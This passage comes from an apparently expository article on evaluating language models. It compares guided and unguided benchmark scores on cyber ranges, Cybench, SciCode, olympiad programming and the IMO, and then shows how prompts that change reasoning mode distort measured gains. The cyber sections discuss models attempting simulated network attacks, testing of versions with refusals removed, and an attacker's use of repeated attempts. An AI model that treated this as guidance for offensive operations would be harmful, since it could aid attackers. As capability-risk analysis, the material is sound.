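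The subtask score can overstate how close a model is to finishing a task, because a model can answer many of the easier questions and still fail at the decisive step. o1-preview had the highest subtask score but found only four flags in either mode.

By 2026, the best models no longer needed the guidance. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench tasks, and it succeeded in all 350 attempts. The system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests, does not mention subtasks. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about frontier models. The competition organisers had published detailed solutions, which may have helped the model if they were in its training data. But outside testers found that it could also complete private tests, including a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

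### OpenAI's cyber range tests

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports tests on two of them. One imitated the network of a small online shop, and the other was a simpler exercise with two computers. In both, the model had to combine several steps, all already known to security experts, to reach protected information.

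OpenAI tested each model with three levels of help:

| Configuration | What the model received | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The goal and a key for logging in | pass@12 |
| With hints | Also a rough plan | pass@12 |
| With solver code | Part of a program that solves the exercise | pass@1 |

No model completed either exercise in the normal configuration or with hints. With the solver code, o3 and o4-mini completed both with fairly high accuracy, while the older o1 and o3-mini completed only the simpler one. OpenAI observed that older models did not always read the code properly, so a model still needs some ability to use even very detailed help.

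The different measures make the contrast stronger, because o3 and o4-mini did better with the code even though pass@1 is stricter than pass@12.

OpenAI also tracked intermediate milestones, which showed an effect of the hints that was not visible in the final scores. In the online shop exercise, o3 and o4-mini got much further with a plan than without one, because the plan named the relevant parts of the network and their rough order. They then got stuck at a step that the solver code helped them get past. In the simpler exercise, o4-mini reached every milestone without help but failed at the last step. OpenAI warns that the milestones are only a rough measure, since some important steps were too hard to detect automatically.

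The company concluded that neither model posed a high risk of carrying out cyber operations autonomously, because neither could complete an exercise without the solver code. It expected later models to do better and had begun building harder tests. It tested versions of the models that don't refuse harmful requests, so refusals don't explain the failures on the online shop exercise.

The conclusion is reasonable for the models acting alone, but the small number of attempts weakens it. OpenAI ran the online shop exercise 30 times in each configuration. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 21% chance of failing 30 times in a row, and a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 new attempts. The simpler exercise had only 16 runs per configuration, so a low success rate is even harder to rule out.

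The result does not show whether the models could help a skilled attacker. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested the models separately, judged that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited assistance. In its tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

### Scientific programming with experts' notes

In other fields, the help may be specialist knowledge. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides 80 research problems from the natural sciences and mathematics into 338 programming steps, each of which requires the model to write a Python function. Scientists wrote background notes with the theory and formulas that the steps require, and the team tested models with and without the notes.

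All ten models were more accurate with the notes, by 4.5 to 10.8 points on individual steps and by 1.5 to 7.7 points on whole problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, solved three of the 65 test problems without the notes and eight with them.

Tian and colleagues interpret the unguided score as a test of scientific knowledge, reasoning and programming together, and the score with the notes as mainly a test of programming and following instructions. On this reading, the low guided scores mean that models could rarely write the programs even with all the necessary science in the prompt.

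Defects in the benchmark caused many of the failures. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, checked all 65 test problems and found 192 defects that made the tests reject correct solutions. Often a problem didn't specify a convention, such as the sign of a quantity, but the test accepted only one choice. Some notes may have specified the convention, in which case part of the original gain came from making the task clearer.

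The team corrected 63 problems and dropped one that it could not repair. It then used the remaining 64 to retest 12 models from 2026, with the notes in the prompt. Accuracy on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. A faulty test can therefore cause a low guided score even when the model has the knowledge and programming ability.

Hu and colleagues also tested five of the models on the corrected problems without the notes. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

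| Model | Steps, without notes | Steps, with notes | Whole problems, without notes | Whole problems, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 95.1 | 65.6 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5 | 97.2 | 51.6 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 57.8 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1 | 90.2 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 68.8 |

The notes added 10 to 22 points on individual steps and 20 to 36 on whole problems. The gain is larger on whole problems because one wrong step makes a problem count as unsolved.

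To find out what the notes contributed, the team examined 31 steps that at least two of the three strongest models in the table had failed without the notes and passed with them. They describe four causes:

- The models could not reliably put together a long derivation. On a problem about particles held by light, three models arrived at three incompatible formulas.
- They replaced an unusual formula in the problem with the standard textbook version. The notes repeated the unusual formula where the model needed it.
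- They got a specialised fact wrong, such as a missing factor of two in the momentum that light transfers.
- They knew the right method but made small programming mistakes, such as halving a quantity twice.

Only the failures involving specialised facts clearly come from missing knowledge. The unusual formula was already in the prompt, and the models made the programming mistakes despite knowing the method. Some of these 31 steps may also reflect luck, because the team selected them for failing in one run and passing in the other. Requiring the same pattern from two models makes luck less likely, but a gain from expert notes still does not show that the model lacked the knowledge in them.

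### Tutors for programming problems

In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming competition for school students. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them unaided, 14.3% when its prompt included the official solutions to two similar problems, and 20.2% when it also reviewed its failed attempts.

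The team then picked 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 had solved with any of these methods. A human tutor who had the official solution discussed each problem with the model. The tutor could mention general concepts, work through an example from the problem or indicate briefly where the program went wrong. The tutor was not allowed to name the correct algorithm, point to the exact faulty lines or explain the problem. The model could write up to five versions of its program but run only one of them, and it had three attempts per problem.

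GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems with the tutor's help, but GPT-3.5 solved none. Shi and colleagues conclude that two models with the same unaided score can differ greatly in how close they are to a solution. GPT-4 could often find a better approach when told that its algorithm was wrong, while GPT-3.5 suggested irrelevant changes.

The comparison between the models is more informative than GPT-4's rise from zero. The team chose problems that had earlier gone unsolved and did not report new unaided attempts, so the gain includes any problems GPT-4 would have solved on another try. The tutors also gave a lot of help. They could judge a program before the model ran it, which made several versions much more useful than several blind guesses. On one problem, GPT-4 succeeded after learning that it should calculate each position from the starting point instead of the current position. Telling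 it this comes close to explaining a misunderstanding, which the rules prohibited.

Still, GPT-3.5's failures show that the help did not simply give away the solutions. GPT-3.5 did benefit from more explicit material, as adding the solution to one similar problem raised its score on the full benchmark from 0.6% to 5.5%. A model may therefore be able to borrow from a finished program even if it cannot act on criticism of its own program.

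### Naming the method at the Mathematical Olympiad

A hint can be as short as the name of a method. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tested Google's model on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The model wrote a solution and tried to improve it. It then checked the solution for errors with a separate prompt and corrected them until the solution passed five checks in a row. It solved five problems, which would earn 35 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal.

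For two of the five problems, the prompt included an extra sentence suggesting a method. One was induction, a standard way to prove a statement for all whole numbers, and the other was analytic geometry, which turns a geometry problem into calculations with coordinates. The model would have fallen well short of gold without these two problems, so the claim in the title depended on whether it needed the suggestions to solve them.

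Huang and Yang acknowledged that naming the two methods gave the model hints, but argued that this mainly saved computation, because the methods are so general that a system with several copies of the model would assign a copy to each. The argument was plausible, but the original experiment could not confirm it. Someone who names one method after seeing the problem has already ruled out many others, and the model might not have pursued the right method far enough by itself.

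They later tested the argument by removing only the two sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved both problems again, using more computation. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 also solved the same five problems without hints. The hints were therefore unnecessary, and the original guided result was a good indication of what the model could do alone with more computation.

### What the two scores mean for risk

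An unguided score is evidence of what a model can do alone, with the tools and number of attempts the test allowed. It is more relevant than the guided score for attacks that a model carries out autonomously, or for users who can describe a goal but not how to reach it. It can still underestimate the danger if a determined user allows more attempts or provides better tools.

A guided score measures what the model can do together with the person who prepared the help, so its relevance depends on who else could provide that help. Anyone can suggest induction, and many users can share a skill file for a common type of task. But a partial program for one network has to come from someone who has already worked out much of the attack. The same guided score would therefore be more worrying if the help was a suggestion or a skill file than if it was a partial program.

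Even a high guided score does not show that the model is useful to an expert. The tutors in the programming experiment had the official solutions and could have submitted them without GPT-4. Measuring the benefit to experts would require comparing how often and how quickly they complete a task with and without the model, which none of these benchmarks does.

Comparing several levels of help gives some idea of how far a model is from succeeding alone. o3 solved the online shop exercise only when given the solver code, while o1 failed even with it, so o3 was probably closer to solving it alone. But the amount of help a model needs can't be converted directly into months of progress or the extra computation required.

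If the help supplies a single missing step, as some of the solution prefixes in *POPE* seem to have done, the distance can be measured in attempts. A model that finds the step in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time from there, solves the problem without help in 0.6% of attempts. It would probably fail all of 30 test runs, but about 115 runs would give it an even chance of at least one success. An attacker who can make that many attempts, recognise a success and avoid detection does not need the hint.

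If a model succeeds with hints but fails without them, developers need to run more unguided attempts before they can treat the failure as reassuring. Failure even with detailed help is stronger evidence that the model is far from succeeding alone, provided that the test accepts correct solutions and the model had enough steps to use the help.

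## When the prompt and the reasoning mode change together

Guided and unguided scores are comparable only if the model used the same reasoning mode in both tests. Adding text to a prompt can also change whether the model reasons before it answers. The measured gain then combines the effect of the help with the effect of the change in reasoning, and the second effect can be large enough to reverse the result.

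### Two ways to get a direct answer

To measure what written reasoning adds, evaluators compare a model's accuracy with reasoning to its accuracy when it answers directly. Most ask for only the final answer, called a *requested answer*, but the model may ignore the request and write out its reasoning anyway. To get a *forced answer*, the evaluator writes the opening of the answer and cuts the model off after a few words, which leaves no room for reasoning.

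Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing had stopped the models from reasoning in their direct answers. The team tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters, and turned off any built-in reasoning mode. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Each model answered each question in three ways, with a prompt to think step by step, with a requested answer, and with a forced answer. For the forced answer, the team opened the answer box and allowed at most 16 more tokens.

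One problem is to find the number that, multiplied by 10, gives the same result as dividing 10 by 2/3. When asked for only the final answer, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters first wrote that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then correctly gave 3/2. When it had to start with the answer, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is the whole calculation instead of the multiplier.

The team counts a requested answer as long if it has more than 16 tokens, and calls the share of long answers w. The average w was 43% on GSM8K and MATH and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but on GSM8K individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. In a sample of answers classified by a language model, about two thirds of the long answers on the two mathematics sets contained a step of reasoning, as did 44% of those on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the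 question. At most 1% of short answers contained a step of reasoning, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasoned.

Other researchers have found the same behaviour. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) notes that Qwen3 models still write words of reflection with reasoning off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off wrote out a reasoning step in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended mathematics questions. Telling the models to answer directly without reasoning lowered the share of answers to such questions that contained a reasoning step from 99.7% to 62.0%. When the team opened the answer box for four of the models and scored only the first answer in it, average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8%.

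An evaluator can also change the reasoning mode by changing the format of the question, without mentioning reasoning. Qwen3-32B wrote out reasoning for 87% of a set of multiple-choice questions, but for only 37% when Lei and colleagues proposed an answer to the same questions and asked whether it was correct.

### How the baseline changes the gain

Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen4-Max, was the most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested on mathematics. With its reasoning mode off, a prompt to think step by step raised its accuracy on 398 MATH questions by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. The gain over requested answers was smaller because 79% of them were long.

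A short calculation shows how this works. Let C be the accuracy with written reasoning and F the accuracy of forced answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as C and short ones as accurate as F. The accuracy of requested answers is then

R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and the gain over them is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

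The assumption is only roughly true. Across the 29 models, long requested answers on MATH were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for step-by-step answers to the same questions. Long answers thus brought most of the benefit of reasoning.

Some models reason without being asked more often than others, so the choice of baseline affects which models seem to gain most. The table compares two larger models on GSM8K, with gains calculated from unrounded accuracies.

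| | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long requested answers, % | 41.4 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy of forced answers, % | 34.5 | 56.2 |
| Accuracy of requested answers, % | 56.4 | 56.5 |
| Accuracy with written reasoning, % | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Gain over requested answers, points | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Gain over forced answers, points | 60.6 | 40.6 |

The Mistral model gains slightly more than the Llama model when the baseline is requested answers, but the Llama model gains 20 points more when the baseline is forced answers. Forcing the answers removes the reasoning that had brought the Llama model level with the Mistral model.

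Among the 29 smaller models, changing the baseline changed which model gained more in 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the prompt's wording and layout reversed the order in only 4% to 8% of pairs. Many of the reversals involved clear differences. On MATH, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines changed order.

Multiplying each forced-answer gain by 1 − w better predicted the order of the requested-answer gains on MATH and GSM8K. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. The correction did not help on HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, where an answer can be long because it is a long name.

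Neither baseline suits every purpose. If users will ask a model for the final answer alone, a requested answer shows what they will get. But requested answers depend more on the exact wording. Rephrasing the request reversed the order of 13% of pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% for forced answers. Forcing an answer, however, can change more than the amount of reasoning. One Qwen model rarely wrote long requested answers on MATH, yet opening the answer box for it raised its accuracy from 36.2% to 50.7%.

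Evaluators can no longer avoid the choice by turning reasoning off, because it cannot be turned off in the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models give a direct answer only if the evaluator asks for one or writes the start of it.

Requested answers also distort comparisons between easy and hard problems, because the models reasoned more often on hard ones. Ariel and colleagues scored a question's difficulty for each model by how often the other models' forced answers to it were wrong. Each increase of 10 percentage points in this error rate multiplied the odds of a long requested answer by 1.11. An increase of 50 points would raise the share of long answers from 43% to about 56%. Under the formula above, the measured gain would fall from 57% to 44% of the forced-answer gain, so a benefit equally large on easy and hard problems would look smaller on the hard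 ones.

### Five examples that stopped the reasoning

In another experiment, Ariel and colleagues put five solved examples before each GSM8K question. The examples gave only questions and final answers. The examples lowered the average accuracy of requested answers by 5.67 points but raised that of forced answers by 2.87 points.

The examples changed the reasoning mode, reducing the share of requested answers that were long from 43.7% to 4.0%. The share fell in 28 of the 29 models. The models apparently imitated the short answers in the examples and stopped reasoning, which lowered accuracy more than the examples raised it. Forced answers involved no reasoning even without the examples, so adding them produced only the small benefit.

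Let R₀ and R₅ be the accuracy of requested answers with no examples and with five, and F₀ and F₅ the same for forced answers. Then

(R₅ − R₀) − (F₅ − F₀) = (R₅ − F₅) − (R₀ − F₀) = −5.67 − 2.87 = −8.54.

The advantage of requested over forced answers therefore shrank by 8.54 points. If this advantage is proportional to the share of long answers, it fell by about 91% when that share dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%, so it must have started at about 9.4 points. That is plausible, because the advantage ranged from 7 to 18 points in a separate run without examples, depending on how the team worded the request.

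Both results are correct. Adding such examples to an ordinary request lowers accuracy on average. But the loss does not show that the examples confused the models about arithmetic, though an evaluator who saw only the requested answers might conclude that. The losses that Wang and colleagues measured with solved examples need a different explanation, because their examples contained full reasoning.

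Examples can also change the mode in the opposite direction, as those with written solutions seem to have done in the experiment by Ge and colleagues. An example's effect can depend more on whether it shows its working than on what it teaches.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of answer-only examples raised accuracy by 21.72 points when only answers in the required format counted. Most of this gain came from better formatting, as the share of responses in the required format rose from 56.0% to 99.0%. When the team also accepted correct answers in other formats, the gain shrank to 1.42 points.

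### Testing all four combinations

The evaluator can fix this with a two-by-two design, testing the same model on the same problems with and without the help, each with reasoning off and on. The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for a test where the help is the first steps of each solution.

| | Without steps | With steps | Gain from the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20 | 50 | 30 |
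| Reasoning on | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Effect of reasoning | 40 | 20 | |

Suppose the evaluator had tested only two of the combinations, reasoning off with the steps (50%) and reasoning on without them (60%). This can easily happen, for example, if an older test always includes worked steps and the developer of a reasoning model advises against them. Reasoning adds 40 points without the steps and 20 with them, but the evaluator would see a difference of only 10 and might conclude that reasoning adds little. The difference is so small because it equals the 40-point effect of reasoning minus the 30 points that the steps add when reasoning is off.

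Comparing the other two combinations, 20% and 70%, instead adds the two effects together, so an evaluator who overlooked the steps would credit reasoning with all 50 points.

The full table also shows how much the gain from the steps depends on the mode. This is the *interaction*, the gain with reasoning on minus the gain with reasoning off:

(70 − 60) − (50 − 20) = 10 − 30 = −20.

Comparing the effects of reasoning gives the same result, 20 − 40 = −20. A negative interaction means that the steps and the reasoning partly replace each other, which would happen if the model can find some of the steps itself when it reasons. Part of the interaction may also come from having less room to improve at higher accuracies. But the steps close 37.5% of the gap to a perfect score with reasoning off and only 25% with it on, so the smaller room for improvement does not explain the whole interaction.

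An interaction is harder to measure than a single gain because it combines the errors of four scores. With 100 problems and independent scores, its standard error in this example is

√((0.2 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.7 · 0.3) / 100) = 0.093,

or about 9 points, so even an interaction of 20 points is only about two standard errors from zero. Using the same problems in all four tests usually reduces this error.

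A comparison of the two modes must also use the same models in both. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested eight ways of prompting on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. For eight models with no reasoning requested, five kinds of prompt that encourage reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points. One of these has the model write its own solved examples first. For four models with reasoning on, no prompt raised accuracy by more than about half a point. Because the two groups contain different models, the gap could reflect the models rather than a negative interaction between prompt and reasoning mode. Preet and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the groups separately.

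### Supplied reasoning, with and without room to continue

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) vary both the prompt and the reasoning mode in a two-by-two comparison, using the model's own earlier reasoning as the help. Three models first reasoned about each problem, and each then received a new prompt with or without that reasoning. In one mode, the model could write freely. In the other, it had to continue from the words "Thus, the answer is", which works much like a forced answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 2025 AIME, with ten attempts at each of the 30 problems.

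| Model | Free, no reasoning supplied | Free, reasoning supplied | Forced, no reasoning supplied | Forced, reasoning supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.3 | 88.0 | 0 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 28.3 | 78.0 | 0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.0 | 91.3 | 4.0 | 91.3 |

When the prompt supplies the reasoning, the mode makes almost no difference. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.1 solves nearly half of the problems when it can write freely, because it reasons again, and none when it must answer at once. The same supplied text thus adds 42 points when the model can write freely and 89 when it must answer at once, an interaction of −47 points. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 7% even when free to write, so allowing a model to reason does not guarantee that it will reason effectively.

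The forced mode mainly measures how well a model can find or reconstruct an answer in a text. Shuffling the lines of the supplied reasoning lowered forced accuracy on AIME by at most 0.4 points. Deleting all the letters, leaving only numbers and symbols, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 1.3 points. Hiding every occurrence of the correct answer lowered it much more, from 91.3% to 73.3%. The model could evidently work out many answers from the remaining text, but it also relied on seeing the answers written out.

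In Chen and colleagues' own results, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy on programming problems by 2 to 10 points. This contradicts their conclusion that the order of the lines hardly matters for any of their models or subjects. The drop makes sense because a program depends on the order of its lines, whereas the answer to an AIME problem is a single number.

### Solved examples with reasoning on and off

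In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) combined solved examples with both reasoning modes. They tested open-weight models on tasks about the letters in a text, such as counting them. One task was to decide whether a string is a palindrome, meaning it reads the same in both directions. The examples showed only the answers. The table gives Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy in per cent on 800 strings, half of them palindromes.

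| | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 91.9 | 89.9 | 95.2 |
| Reasoning on | 95.5 | 81.9 | 88.6 |
| Effect of reasoning, points | +3.6 | −8.0 | −6.6 |

Four examples raised accuracy by 3.3 points with reasoning off and lowered it by 6.9 points with reasoning on, an interaction of −10.2 points. An evaluator who compared only reasoning off with four examples (95.2%) and reasoning on with none (95.5%) would see a difference of 0.3 points and miss both effects.

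The result with four examples is hard to explain by chance. The statistics that Larni and colleagues report imply that the model judged 55 strings correctly with reasoning off but incorrectly with it on, and 2 the other way round. The difference of 53 strings is about seven standard errors. The model failed to recognise 91 of the 400 palindromes with reasoning on and 37 with it off.

The team suggests that reasoning interferes with a task the model can already do, but this does not explain why reasoning helped when there were no examples. The answer-only examples may have shortened the reasoning, as they did with the models that Ariel's team tested. Reasoning lengths would help to test this, but the paper does not give them for this model. The particular examples may also have been misleading, and a test with several different sets would show whether they were.

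The other models' results show that the labels "on" and "off" can be unreliable. With four examples, Gemma4-31B had the same accuracy in both modes on four of the six tasks, for both English and random text. Larni and colleagues conclude that its reasoning added nothing useful, but they recorded an average of zero reasoning tokens with reasoning on. The count may be faulty, since it is also zero for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. If the count is right, Gemma did not reason in either mode, and the comparison does not measure the value of reasoning.

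A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters did far better with reasoning "on" than "off". But the model could still reason when the setting was "off"; the software just didn't record the reasoning separately. The "off" setting also came with a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192. With four examples, 38% of the "off" responses contained no readable answer. The apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come mostly from a higher token limit and a readable format.

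### Further controls

The prompts need to be identical apart from the help and the reasoning switch. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of two letters appears more often in a sequence. It gave the models the same messages in both modes, with no instruction for or against reasoning. Evaluators also need to check that the switch worked. Preet and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens and found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested none, so they left it out of the comparison between the two modes.

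If the prompt includes solved examples, both reasoning modes need the same ones in the same order. Examples with only answers and examples with full working should be separate conditions, because they can push a model towards opposite modes.

The limit on response length can affect accuracy as much as the help in the prompt. Ariel and colleagues also ran eight of their models with the built-in reasoning mode on. Accuracy on MATH was 85.5% with a limit of 30,720 tokens. When they cut the same responses off at 3,072 tokens, accuracy fell to 51.7%, slightly below the 53.3% for requested answers with the mode off. If they had used only the shorter limit, the reasoning mode would have seemed not to improve accuracy.

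The evaluator tests three prompts in each mode: the problem alone, the problem with irrelevant text of the same length as the help, and the problem with the help. The difference in accuracy between the last two measures the effect of the help's content. The problem-only prompt is still necessary because irrelevant text can also change accuracy. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition problems immediately. Meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

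The position of the irrelevant text matters too. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, while filler before the question did not help. The irrelevant text therefore needs to go where the help would go, which is before the question for solved examples and after it for a solution prefix. The number of examples also needs to stay the same, because *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes multiplication tests in which the kinds of filler that did the most harm without examples worked best with five or ten.

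*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* reports a programming result that shows why this control matters. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had to write its program at once, it solved no problems without supplied reasoning, 20.6% with random words in place of the reasoning, and 27.2% with its own reasoning in scrambled word order. So only about 7 of the 27 points gained came from having the right words. The score of zero probably reflects a fault in how the model responded to the bare prompt. Even when it did not have to write the program at once, it solved only 4.2% of the problems, compared with 49.0% for the much smaller OLMo model.

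Finally, the evaluator has to measure difficulty on separate runs, so that problems selected for their failures do not inflate the gain. Comparisons between models have the same problem. If a model's baseline accuracy comes out 5 points too low by chance, the model looks 5 points weaker and its gain looks 5 points larger. Many such errors would make it seem that weak models gain most. Ariel and colleagues avoided this by taking the accuracy and the gain from different versions of the prompt.

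Difficulty also depends on the mode. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts with reasoning off and 90% with it on, the problem is hard in the first mode and easy in the second. To test whether hard problems gain most, researchers therefore have to group the problems by difficulty separately for each mode.
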